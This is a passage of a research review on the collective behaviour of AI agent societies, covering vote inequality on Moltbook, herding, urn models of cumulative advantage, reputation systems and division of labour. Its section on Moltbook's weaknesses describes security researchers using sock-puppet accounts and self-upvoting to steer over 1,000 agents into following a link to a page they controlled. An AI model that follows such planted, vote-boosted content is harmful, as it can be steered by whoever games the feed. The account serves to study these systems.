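The largest source of evidence outside the laboratory is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, comment, vote and collect approval points called karma, much as people do on Reddit. The site can rank posts by votes, which creates a loop like the one in the song experiment.

Popularity on Moltbook is extremely unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 12 days around the launch and found a Gini coefficient of 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for the number of posts. Accounts that joined early received a disproportionate share of attention. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until October, collecting 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Comments, posts per community and subscribers all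 had heavy-tailed distributions, in which most items receive very little and a few receive a great deal. Human sites show the same pattern.

Votes differed from those on human sites in one respect. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many. Downvotes made up only 0.31% of all votes by agents.

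#### Agents did not write what earned votes

If agents learned from votes, their later posts should resemble their most successful earlier ones. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* by dividing each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example groups of ten. They then measured whether each group moved closer in meaning to the highest-scoring 30% of posts in the previous group and away from the lowest-scoring 30%.

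On average, it did neither. The results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts, which removes any real link between content and votes. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's later posts more like it. A handful of agents were the most influential on any given day, but the group kept changing, so the site had no lasting leaders in its first weeks.

Using the first month of data, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach a different conclusion. It reports that agents with high karma posted more after their most upvoted post, and that 71% of the 9,214 agents that could be tested then wrote posts less like their stated personas. However, the study only compared posts before and after, without a comparison group of similar agents that had received few votes. Agents drifted from their personas during their first week in any case.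 A wave of token trading could also have added to the drift, since 57% of all posts followed a fixed trading format, and most of those appeared on a single day.

The two studies also measured different things, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving towards whatever won votes. The comparison with shuffled scores tests learning from votes more directly, and it found no such learning.

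#### How both can be true

Unequal popularity depends on what agents read and vote for, so it can arise even if agents never change what they write in response to votes. For example, a site can concentrate attention by showing everyone the same leading posts. The song experiment was similar in that each agent acted only once and so could not learn from feedback.

Such patterns can arise even among agents with little memory. In an unplanned case in June 2026, thousands of agents taking a timed test discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and began using it to help one another. Each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced the main patterns, including the heavy-tailed distribution of the number of agents who met on each page, with three simple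 models in which agents copy what is already visible. Copying alone can therefore produce this inequality, although other processes could produce similar distributions.

#### Why Moltbook is weak evidence about votes

Faults in the site could have produced some of the same patterns. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports an investigation by two researchers at the security company Zenity Labs. They found that some posts stayed at the top of the "hot" list for more than 17 days, although the site should have replaced them with newer ones. Agents checked the site every 30 minutes by default, so they kept seeing and commenting on the same posts. The site also cancelled upvotes when new votes came in, which the researchers say explains why popular posts had so many comments and so few votes.

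The cancelled votes matter for both findings about Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations for the shortage of upvotes in large discussions, but a fault of this kind was not among them. And if the site miscounted votes, agents had poor feedback to learn from, so their failure to adapt may be weaker evidence about the agents than it appears.

Many accounts were also not independent agents. An investigation by the security company Wiz, which De Marzo and colleagues cite, traced the 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Anyone could tell an agent exactly what to post. Spam programs had written about half of all the comments in the data, concentrated on 0.8% of posts. De Marzo and colleagues removed those posts before their analysis.

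The Zenity researchers showed how easily someone could exploit the site. They opened several accounts, published posts linking to a page they controlled and upvoted those posts to make them visible. Within a week, more than 1,000 agents had followed the link. The early votes resemble Chupilkin's invented selections, but the researchers also chose topics and wording that appealed to agents, so their success does not measure the effect of votes alone.

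Moltbook has no parallel version without visible votes, so its data can show that attention is unequal but not which posts would have succeeded if agents had judged them independently.

#### Chirper.ai

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed a year of activity on Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents with less human interference. In 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents, they found that similar agents tended to connect and connected agents influenced each other, as happens among people.

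Agents on Chirper.ai start with a backstory and then act without human intervention. Hashemi and Macy report that the agents remember their own past posts and actions, and can look up trending posts, like or dislike posts and follow other agents. Memory and lasting connections give influence more time to build up than it has on Moltbook, where *Let There Be Claws* found that the median account was active for 2.48 minutes.

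The contrast does not prove that memory made the difference, because Moltbook agents could have memories too, and the researchers measured influence in different ways over very different periods. It is also hard to separate influence from existing similarity when similar agents connect with each other. Chirper.ai therefore shows that Moltbook's lack of visible learning does not hold for all agent societies, but it does not test whether vote counts lead agents to worse choices.

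### Why did models herd here but not as investors?

In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, models never followed the trend, even when doing so would have been profitable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models usually kept prices near an asset's real value in a market where human traders tend to create bubbles. This study did not test herding directly. Like Hansen and Lee's experiment, it suggests that models can be less swayed by a crowd than people are, but most models in the song experiment were more swayed than people.

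Differences in capability are unlikely to explain this. The traders ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and in the song experiment the less capable models herded most. The tasks also differ in three ways that could explain it.

| | Investments | Songs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of an agent's own signal | 70% | None | None |
| Correct answer | Yes, the asset is worth 0 or 100 | No | No |
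| What an agent can examine | One asset | Four of 48 songs | All 114 abstracts |
| Effect of others' choices | Models never followed the trend | Most models herded more than people | Choices narrowed, but the ranking barely changed |

The traders mostly calculated from the 70% signal strength stated in their prompt. An agent looking at song titles has no such figure, but it does see an exact recommendation count. A plausible explanation for both results is that models rely on whichever information is easiest to turn into a decision. For the traders this was their own signal, and for the music listeners it was the count.

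Following a mistaken crowd loses an investor money, but it is less clear that an agent makes an error by recommending a popular song, since popularity may be relevant to what it should recommend to others. Models copy even when a task has a right answer. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents searched for the location with the highest payoff. Language-model agents copied more often than people did, but their copying correlated only weakly with their payoffs (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for agents that followed standard search algorithms). The models seemed to copy where others were searching without paying enough attention to how well those others were doing.

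Every investor considers the same asset, so the crowd can affect only whether they buy or sell. In the song experiment, agents read only some of the songs, and counts also influence which ones. This limited attention may explain some of the herding, since agents herded less when they could read 12 songs instead of four. It can't explain all of it, because counts still narrowed choices in the papers experiment, where every agent saw every abstract.

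No experiment has yet varied all three conditions with the same models. In one useful test, researchers would tell music agents how often their first impression of a title matches their opinion after reading the lyrics. If herding then fell sharply, that would show that an important cause of herding is that agents don't know how accurate their first impressions are. In another test, researchers would remove the 70% figure from the trading prompt and let agents judge the asset from a written report, to see whether they began to follow the trend.

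## When does an early lead become permanent rank?

In the song experiments, the first 30 agents' choices often predicted what later agents recommended. Agents themselves can gain a lead in a similar way, through cumulative advantage. If early jobs bring an agent points, and points bring it more jobs, it can pull ahead of others that are just as good.

Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He named this effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given". Early in one physicist's career, famous colleagues got the credit for ideas he had also worked out, and later he got credit for other people's ideas. Merton also described a "ratchet effect", in which scientists who reach a certain level of eminence rarely fall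 far below it.

Merton thought that giving famous scientists extra credit could be unfair to individuals and still help science. Any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, so a famous name on a paper could help chemists notice a new result they would otherwise have missed. Rank can also help AI agents that cannot read everything notice new results, provided that the top-ranked agents are good.

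Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, turned the idea that success breeds success into a statistical model. A success raises the chance of further success, but a lack of success carries no penalty. Citation counts, which can only rise, fit this model.

### Two equally good agents

The simplest model of cumulative advantage is an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. In the version here, two equally good agents start with one point each, and each job adds a point to the agent that gets it. If the agents have x₁ and x₂ points, the chance that agent 1 gets the next job is:

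x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

The power β sets how strongly points attract jobs.

#### Chances proportional to points

With β = 1, each agent has an even chance of getting the first job, and whoever gets it has a 2/3 chance of getting the second. Each agent therefore has a 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 chance of getting both jobs, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. After three jobs, the four possible splits each have probability 1/4. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes that the splits remain equally likely at every step. After 100 jobs, a split of 100 to 0 is as likely as 50 to 50, and there is a 22% chance that one agent has done at least 90 of them.

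Each agent's share eventually settles, because one more point hardly changes a large total. But according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the value it settles on is random and can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who watched only one run might see a steady 80 to 20 split and conclude that one agent was better.

#### Chances proportional to points squared

With β = 2, the agent that gets the first job leads by two points to one and has a 4/5 chance of getting the second. If it keeps winning, its chances rise to 9/10 and then 16/17. After the first job, it has a 54% chance of getting every later one. There always comes a point after which one agent gets every job, and 88% of the time it is the agent that got the first one.

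*Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) gives a general test for such a monopoly. Let F(j) be the weight of an agent with j points. A monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/F(j) over all j is finite, and otherwise it never happens. If weight is the square of points, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so a monopoly is certain. If weight equals points, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a monopoly never happens.

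To see why the test works, suppose each agent waits a random time for its next point, on average 1/F(j) when it has j points. If these times are suitably distributed, the agents gain points in any given order with the same probability as in the urn. If the average waits add up to a finite total, an agent can collect infinitely many points in a finite time. The first agent to do so takes all the remaining jobs, and the other gains no more points.

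#### Powers below one

With β = 0.5, an agent with 100 points is only twice as likely to get the next job as one with 25. It holds 80% of the pair's points but has a 67% chance of getting the next job, so its share falls and the two shares even out over time.

*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes how, for powers between 1/2 and 1, one of two agents eventually takes a permanent lead, although both shares approach one half. A leaderboard showing only rank would from then on always list that agent first, even though the two had done almost the same amount of work.

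| Power β | Long-run shares of two equal agents | Does one agent lead for good? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | Equal | No |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Equal | Yes |
| 1 | Any split is equally likely | Yes |
| Above 1 | One agent gets nearly everything | Yes |

In a real system, the power β depends on how clients choose. If they pick an agent at random in proportion to its points, β is 1. If they always pick the agent with the most points, β is effectively infinite, and the agent that gets the first job gets all the later ones.

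### When does the better agent still win?

*On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) adds a difference in quality by multiplying each agent's weight by a fixed number. Let r be the better agent's number divided by the other's. If r = 1.5 and the agents have equal points, the better one has a 60% chance of getting the next job.

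When β is 1 or less, the better agent is certain to take the lead for good. With r = 1.5 and β = 0.5, it ends up with 2.25 times as many jobs as the other. With β = 1, its share approaches 100%, but this can take an extremely long time if the agents are similar. For r = 1.1 and one point each at the start, the chance that the agents draw level at some point after t jobs falls no faster than t^−0.1, so cutting that chance to a tenth takes roughly ten billion times as many jobs.

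When β is above 1, the weaker agent can win, meaning it ends up with nearly all the work. With β = 2, this happens in 31% of cases when r = 1.5 and in 20% when r = 2. The outcome depends largely on which agent gets the first job. With r = 1.5, the better agent wins 96% of the time if it gets that job and only 27% of the time if it doesn't.

Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proved that when two agents are equally good and the power is above 1, whichever holds more than half of the points after many have been awarded will most likely keep its lead.

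### A good newcomer that nobody tries

Points in the urn count jobs, so they are weak evidence of how well an agent worked. Even with a better measure and honest scores, an early lead can become permanent.

Suppose an incumbent succeeds at 60% of its jobs. Its record of 59 successes in 98 jobs gives it a score of 60/100, or 0.6, by the basic reputation formula. A newcomer would succeed at 90% but has no record, so it starts at 0.5. A client that always hires the agent with the top score keeps hiring the incumbent, whose score stays near 0.6, and never tries the newcomer, whose score stays at 0.5. Over the next 100 jobs, the client gets about 60 successes instead of about 90.

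The chance that bad luck ever pulls the incumbent's score below 0.5 is only about 1 in 5,000. More data on the incumbent doesn't help, because the missing information is about the newcomer. With the forgetting factor described earlier, the score would rest on no more than ten jobs' worth of evidence. It would then swing widely enough to drop below 0.5 fairly often, which would give the newcomer a chance.

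One success would raise the newcomer's score to 0.67 and put it ahead. A failure on its first job would leave it at 0.33, and a success followed by a failure would bring it back to 0.5. Even this very good agent has a 19% chance of being behind after one or two jobs, and the client would then stop hiring it. A fair trial therefore takes several jobs, which exploration bonuses and lotteries can provide.

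### Do agents choose stronger partners?

In the urn and the hiring example, a fixed rule assigns the work. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let language-model agents decide how much to communicate with one another. Each agent held one of five pieces of text that together answered a question, so it needed the others. There were two types of agent, which differed in their model, their assigned role or both. A network began with two agents of each type and no links, and grew for 100 steps:

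1. In half of the steps, a program adds a new agent and pairs it with existing ones. In the other half, it pairs existing agents with each other. It makes three pairings per step.
2. To pick an existing agent, the program first picks a type, and the more communication a type already has, the likelier the program is to pick it. It then picks any agent of that type with equal probability.
3. One agent in each pair, the sender, writes a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it.
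4. The receiver accepts or refuses, and sets how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to allow.
5. The program scales the new links so that every step adds the same total amount of communication.

Preferential attachment is therefore partly built into the protocol. In the second step, the program gives prominent types more exposure whatever the agents think of them. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify this on the grounds that agents see only part of a large network. The agents' own preferences affect the outcome only when a receiver answers. Because the program picks evenly among agents of the same type, the experiment is more about the rank of types than the rank of individual agents.

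#### Why the shares settle in one place

Let θ be one type's share of all communication so far, and F(θ) the share of new communication it can expect. After t steps, the share changes by:

change in θ = (share of new communication − θ) / (t + 1)

The changes get smaller as the network grows and luck averages out, so θ drifts towards a value where F(θ) = θ. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that there is only one such value, and that every run ends there, if F is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different shares closer together by at least a fixed proportion.

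With the default settings, and with receivers that treat both types alike, their formulas give F(θ) = 0.2 + 0.6θ, where θ is a type's current share of communication and F(θ) is its expected share of what the next step adds. A type with 90% of the communication can expect 74% of what is added, and a type with 10% can expect 26%, so both shares move towards 50%. The constant 0.2 arises because half of the new agents belong to each type and the program gives every agent some baseline chance.

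Suppose the receivers' preferences add 0.05 to one type's expected share. That type's share then settles where θ = 0.25 + 0.6θ, which gives θ = 0.625. In every run, the feedback turns a preference of 5 percentage points into a lead of 12.5 points over an even share.

The urn behaves differently because early results affect later shares. With β = 1, F(θ) = θ, so any share can last, and early luck determines which one does. With β = 2, an agent with a 60% share gets an expected 69% of new jobs, so shares move away from the middle and one agent takes over. An early lead alone can then keep an agent on top, whereas in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's model a type keeps its lead only while agents prefer it.

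The theorem assumes a single resting point, so it doesn't prove that real agents behave this way. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy fitted the model to the agents' decisions, its predictions for the 100 steps were off by about 10% on average for a pair of GPT models and 11% for a pair of Gemini models.

#### Stronger models and favoured roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured a type's prominence as the ratio of the communication it sent to the communication it received. A high ratio means that others listen to the type more than it listens to them.

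When the types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually had the higher ratio. GPT-4.1 became more central than GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B than Llama 3.1 8B. Commercial models also tended to outrank open ones from other families. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this capability-aligned dominance.

Role prompts could produce the opposite. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, "explainers" became more central than "verifiers", "proponents" more than "opponents", and "comprehensive analysts" more than "selective analysts". The researchers then ran the favoured role in each pair on a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and gave the other role the stronger one. The favoured roles generally remained more central. The paper calls this capability-misaligned dominance, or a glass-ceiling effect.

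The instructions to receivers may explain much of both results. The prompt included each agent's role and model name, so receivers may have favoured a stronger model because they recognised its name. "Stronger" here means newer or larger, not necessarily better on these questions. Receivers also had instructions to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident a pitch was. Those criteria suit an explainer better than a verifier, whose job is to find faults.

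#### What happens to true and false claims

Zhang and Krishnamurthy next froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on 50 questions. When the more reliable agents were central, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share making false claims fell. When less reliable agents were central, the reverse happened. False claims from central agents also reached more of the network than false claims from agents at the edge, which often went no further. All the agents in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the test compares agents that were more reliable at the task with agents that were less reliable, not stronger models with weaker ones.

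In the last test, the researchers weakened the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every link through which the favoured type sent information to the other, for example from explainers to verifiers. Larger subtractions modestly increased truthful answers when the favoured type was the less reliable one, and gradually reduced them when it was the more reliable one. The quality of answers in debates followed the same pattern.

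A designer who wants to use this correction must first know which agents are reliable, and can't tell that from prominence alone. The test also kept the program's rule giving prominent types extra exposure, and changed only how much one type could send to the other. It shows that moving attention towards reliable agents helps, but not what would happen without the extra exposure.

### Do identical agents form an elite?

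Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for inequality in groups where it could not reflect differences in ability. Each group had 8 to 512 agents, all with the same model, basic instructions and tools. The agents worked on questions, reasoning, programming and planning for 20 steps, and kept no memory between runs. The researchers recorded which agent made each claim, such as a proposed solution or a critique, and which earlier claims that claim built on, across about 98,000 runs.

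Work was more concentrated in larger groups. The Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions was 0.20 in groups of 8 and 0.39 in groups of 512, and the share of work done by the busiest 10% of agents rose from 17% to 29%. Chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.18 if agents made ten contributions each on average. It could explain the rise only if agents in large groups made fewer contributions each.

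Venkatesh and Cui attribute the concentration to preferential attachment, because agents tended to build on claims others had already built on. They fitted the same kind of power as in the urn and found values from 0.07 for a small Qwen model to 0.16 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.16, a claim with 100 times as much activity as another is only about twice as likely to attract the next contribution. In an urn with two equal agents, such a weak power would produce equal shares and no lasting leader. The comparison is loose, because agents keep making new claims and 20 steps are too few to show a long-run pattern, but it gives no reason to expect these elites to last.

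The pattern of links between agents also affected how unevenly the work was shared. With GPT-4o mini, the busiest 10% of agents did 32% of the work in star-shaped networks, where messages pass through one central agent, and 17% in chains. An agent can therefore do more than its share because of its position. The study measured how much each agent contributed, so its "elite" agents were busy but not necessarily trusted or right.

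Concentration also coincided with failure, as 68% of the runs with the most activity failed. As chains of related claims grew, agents handed out more subtasks and contradicted each other more, but seldom merged the results. Merging made up 19% of events in a typical chain and 8% in the largest 1% of chains. Hard tasks could cause both heavy activity and failure, so this pattern alone does not show that poor merging caused the failures.

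An intervention by Venkatesh and Cui gives better evidence. Their program watched for chains in which disagreement was growing faster than merging, and made the agents combine their results before continuing. Success rates rose by 2% to 12% relative to their previous level, with the largest gains where merging had lagged most. The busiest agents' share of the work also fell, but they still did more than the rest.

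### Rank that follows conduct

Reputation can reflect how agents actually behave if they judge each other on behaviour they can see. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* with a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores the partner from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to stay connected to the partner and whether to gossip about it to another agent.

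Twenty agents played three games in which each could gain at the others' expense:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.
- **Energy saving:** agents decide whether to join a voluntary scheme that helps everyone but inconveniences them.
- **Investment:** one agent invests money, which doubles, and the other can share the proceeds as agreed or break its promise.

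The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| System | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made most of the difference, and gossip added little. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers reran the prisoner's dilemma experiment with a Qwen and a Gemini model, and 95% of choices were cooperative with RepuNet, compared with 10% and 25% without it. Their prompts described half of the agents as self-interested, so the system must have changed the behaviour of many of those agents, as well as sorting good partners from bad.

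Agents with high reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with low ones. Reputation correlated strongly with cooperation in all three games, which is partly to be expected because agents rated their partners on how those partners had just treated them. The games did not test skill, so the results do not show whether such ratings would identify the agents that are best at a job.

An agent that cuts a link also stops getting new evidence about its former partner, as with the newcomer that nobody hires. Gossip could fill the gap, but an agent can't form a link with another that it knows only from gossip. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, and it was mostly about agents that already had good reputations. Ren and colleagues do not report whether an isolated agent that began to cooperate could win back its partners. Most of the isolated agents in their games had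 exploited others. But if the scores measured skill, an agent that failed its first job through bad luck could be cut off too, with no chance to show its ability.

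## When does reputation turn agents into useful specialists?

Ratings for cooperation help agents avoid partners that cheat, but they don't show which partner should write a proof and which should write code. Reputation can help agents divide work well only if it reflects how good each agent is at each kind of task. The group can then gain because its agents do what they are relatively good at, improve with practice and know whom to ask about the rest.

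### One score or one per skill

Suppose a group receives equal numbers of proofs and coding jobs. Agent A succeeds at 90% of proofs and 60% of coding jobs, while agent B succeeds at 50% of proofs and 80% of coding jobs.

| Who does the work | Proofs | Code | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does everything | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| B does everything | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| A and B get jobs at random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
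| A does proofs, B does code | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| A does code, B does proofs | 50% | 60% | 55% |

If both agents have done an even mix of jobs, a client that sees only an overall score for each one, 0.75 for A and 0.65 for B, sends every job to A. If the client sees a score for each skill, it sends proofs to A and code to B, and the success rate rises from 75% to 85%.

A single overall score for each agent can also undo a good division of labour. Once A does only proofs and B only code, their scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so a client that sees only those scores sends all the work to A again.

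Dividing the work can help even when one agent is better at everything. Economists call this comparative advantage, which David Ricardo applied to trade between countries in 1817. Suppose B succeeds at only 55% of coding jobs and A has time for only half of the jobs. A is then better at both tasks, by 40 percentage points on proofs and 5 on code. The group succeeds at 72.5% of jobs if A takes the proofs and at 55% if A takes the code. A client that always picks the top scorer misses this division because A has the top score for both skills, so the client also has to consider how busy A is.

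Separate scores for each skill take more jobs to become reliable than a single overall score. With the original success rates, B has the higher coding score only 64% of the time after five coding jobs each, and about 89% of the time after 20. If a system scores ten skills and each job tests one of them, each agent has to do ten times as many jobs for every score to be as reliable as a single score would be.

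### Practice and knowing whom to ask

Agents that start out identical can still gain from specialising if their skills grow with use. A language model usually doesn't change while it works, but an agent can save notes, tested code and records of past mistakes. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, used a simple formula for learning by doing in a simulated village where agents produce three goods:

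output of a good = share of time spent on it × log(1 + skill)

Each round, an agent's skill at a good rises by the share of time it spent on that good. Suppose two agents start with a skill of 2 at all three goods. After 30 rounds, an agent that divides its time equally has a skill of 12 at each and produces log(13), or 2.56 units per round. An agent that makes only one good has a skill of 32 and produces log(33), or 3.50 units, which is 36% more. Which good an agent specialises in makes no difference at the start, but after 30 rounds, switching to another good would greatly reduce its output.

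A specialist is of little use to agents that can't find it. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called a group's shared knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". If only one of ten agents can repair a database, a client that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average to find that agent, but only one attempt if the agents have reliable scores for database work.

### How a small difference becomes a division of labour

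Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg showed in 1996 how an insect colony can divide work without scores or a manager. In their model, each task produces a stimulus s, such as the signals of hungry larvae. The stimulus grows while the task waits and shrinks as workers do it. Each worker has a response threshold t for the task, and the probability that an idle worker takes it is:

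s² / (s² + t²)

A worker whose threshold t equals the stimulus s has a 50% chance of responding. For AI agents, s could be the number of unanswered database questions and t an agent's reluctance to take one.

With thresholds of 2 and 10 and a stimulus of 2, the first worker responds 50% of the time and the second 4%. The first worker keeps the stimulus low by doing the work, so the second rarely responds. If the first worker leaves, the stimulus rises, and when it reaches 10 the second responds 50% of the time. Similarly, in ants of the genus *Pheidole*, large workers take over the small workers' tasks when most of the small ones are gone.

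Fixed thresholds of 4 and 5 produce only a mild division of labour, because the first worker is at most 1.56 times as likely to respond as the second. In 1998 the same three researchers let a worker's threshold for a task fall while the worker does the task and rise while it doesn't. If the steps up and down are equal, a threshold below the stimulus tends to fall further, and one above it tends to rise. The table shows the effect with a stimulus of 4.5.

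| Thresholds | First agent responds | Second agent responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 56% | 45% |
| 3 and 6 | 69% | 36% |
| 1 and 8 | 95% | 24% |

As the first agent clears more of the work, the stimulus falls too. At a stimulus of 2, the agents in the last row respond 80% and 6% of the time.

Reputation can have the same effect as a falling threshold. An agent that repairs one database gets a better database score, which brings it more database work. As in the urn model, luck can decide which of two similar agents ends up with more of the work. The threshold model explains how a division of labour forms, but the agents need not be any better at the tasks they end up with.

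### Have agents specialised in experiments?

Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a market that combines an overall reputation with a score for each skill. It ranks the agents for each task by:

rank score = λ₁ × skill match + λ₂ × reputation − λ₃ × current workload

The λs are fixed weights, and the skill match is the agent's average score on the skills the task needs. After each task, the agent's reputation and its scores for those skills move towards the latest result.

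The market had 20 agents based on GPT-4 and ran for 50 rounds. Each round had five household tasks, each requiring two to four of ten skills. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last, and the paper reports that specialists emerged. As evidence, it counts how many agents had each skill as their best at the end. Spatial reasoning was the best skill for four agents, and breaking tasks into steps was the best for three.

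However, even a generalist has a best skill. If each of 20 agents' best skills were picked at random from ten, at least four agents would share the same one more than three quarters of the time.

The paper's other measure, entropy, suggests instead that the agents did not specialise. It describes how evenly an agent's scores are spread over the ten skills, from 0 bits if one skill has all the weight to 3.32 bits if all are equal. The average was 2.31 bits at the start and 2.315 at the end, about the same as for an agent with five equally strong skills. No agent fell below 1.4 bits, the researchers' threshold for a specialist. Qi and colleagues write that agents "retained generalist profiles", although the paper's next part describes emerging specialists.

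The agents had little chance to specialise. Each agent received 12 or 13 of the 250 tasks on average, which gave it about four results per skill. Each task was marked only as a success or failure overall, so the result gave little information about which skill had caused it. Every agent began with an overall reputation of 0.5 and ended between 0.43 and 0.56, so overall reputation hardly distinguished the agents either.

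The success rate could still have risen because the market matched tasks better to agents that already differed. Agents did become more selective, bidding for 92% of tasks at first and 55% later. But a formula decided whether each task succeeded, using the agent's recorded skills as if they were its real ones. Raising an agent's navigation score could therefore make it more likely to succeed at navigation, which wouldn't happen with a real agent. The simulation therefore cannot show whether such scores would identify the agents that are best at a task.

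#### Stable roles without specialists

In the village simulation by Ji and colleagues, 18 agents chose each round how to divide their time among the three goods. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no family. Agents formed communities with those they trusted, discussed who should make what, and shared the goods according to each agent's preferences. Every agent needed all three goods, and its benefit depended on the one that was scarcest relative to its needs.

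The researchers measured the "lock-in" of the division of labour on a scale with a maximum of 1. It reached 0.972 when all agents began with identical skills and 0.985 when each group began with a different strength. It then barely changed from round to round, which the researchers take as evidence of stable specialisation.

But lock-in is a cosine similarity, which is 1 whenever two lists of numbers have the same proportions, and the paper gives two versions of the lists. The first compares an agent's skills with how it divides its time. An agent that is equally skilled at making all three goods and spends a third of its time on each scores 1, as does one that knows and makes only one good. The second compares an agent's skills with its preferences as a consumer. An agent whose skills match what it wants to consume scores 1, although that describes self-sufficiency better than a division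 of labour. A high score can therefore mean that agents have settled into a pattern without specialising.

Reputation doesn't seem to have caused the lock-in. Each agent privately rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5. When the researchers removed these ratings, along with the agents' emotional and moral judgements of each other, lock-in with DeepSeek-V3 was 0.979, compared with 0.971 for the full system.

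Groups that began with different strengths ended with 7% to 11% more total benefit than groups with identical skills. This fits comparative advantage, but the production formula already favours unequal skills. An agent that starts with a skill of 4 at its main good makes 46% more of it per hour than one that starts with 2. A comparison with agents that had to split their time evenly would show how much the division of labour itself contributed.

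### Does the division improve results?

Training can lead agents to divide work without reputation scores. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a small company. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, giving each a role and a set of tools. All of them run on the same model, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done. Training rewards every agent for the group's total result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

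Over 200 training steps, the chief executives changed whom they hired for software projects. The share of building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the shares of leading and checking roles rose by 11.5 and 13.5 points. On software tests outside the training tasks, the shares moved in the same directions but by smaller amounts, 7.7, 4.8 and 5.1 points respectively.

Agents with the new titles also behaved differently. Lead engineers made twice as many tool calls that produced work as other hired agents, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. They were the main builders and also the agents that others consulted most. Their colleagues read a lead's work log 15 times as often as they read each other's.

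Zarov and colleagues tested whether teams did better than a single agent or eight agents that worked separately. With the eight separate agents, the same model read all their answers and picked one.

| Test | One agent | Team with up to eight hires | Eight separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 25.2% |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5% | 57.4% | 50.4% |
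| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 35.8% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 49.4% |
| Changes to existing software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |

Teams had the clearest advantage on professional tasks and research reports, where agents can work on different parts and combine them. For obscure facts, eight agents searching separately did better, since one success was enough if the model could recognise it. Across 14 tests, teams averaged less than a point higher than separate agents, but the separate agents took about 1.8 times as long.

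Software teams changed their roles substantially during training, but this doesn't show that a large software team is useful. On two of the three coding tests, a team with up to eight hires did worse than one agent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a team with up to two hires did best, at 35.3%. The average team score across 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, but the model was also learning to do the tasks better. Giving the fully trained model its early hiring pattern and comparing the results would test the effect of the roles alone.

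### Does expertise survive a majority of non-experts?

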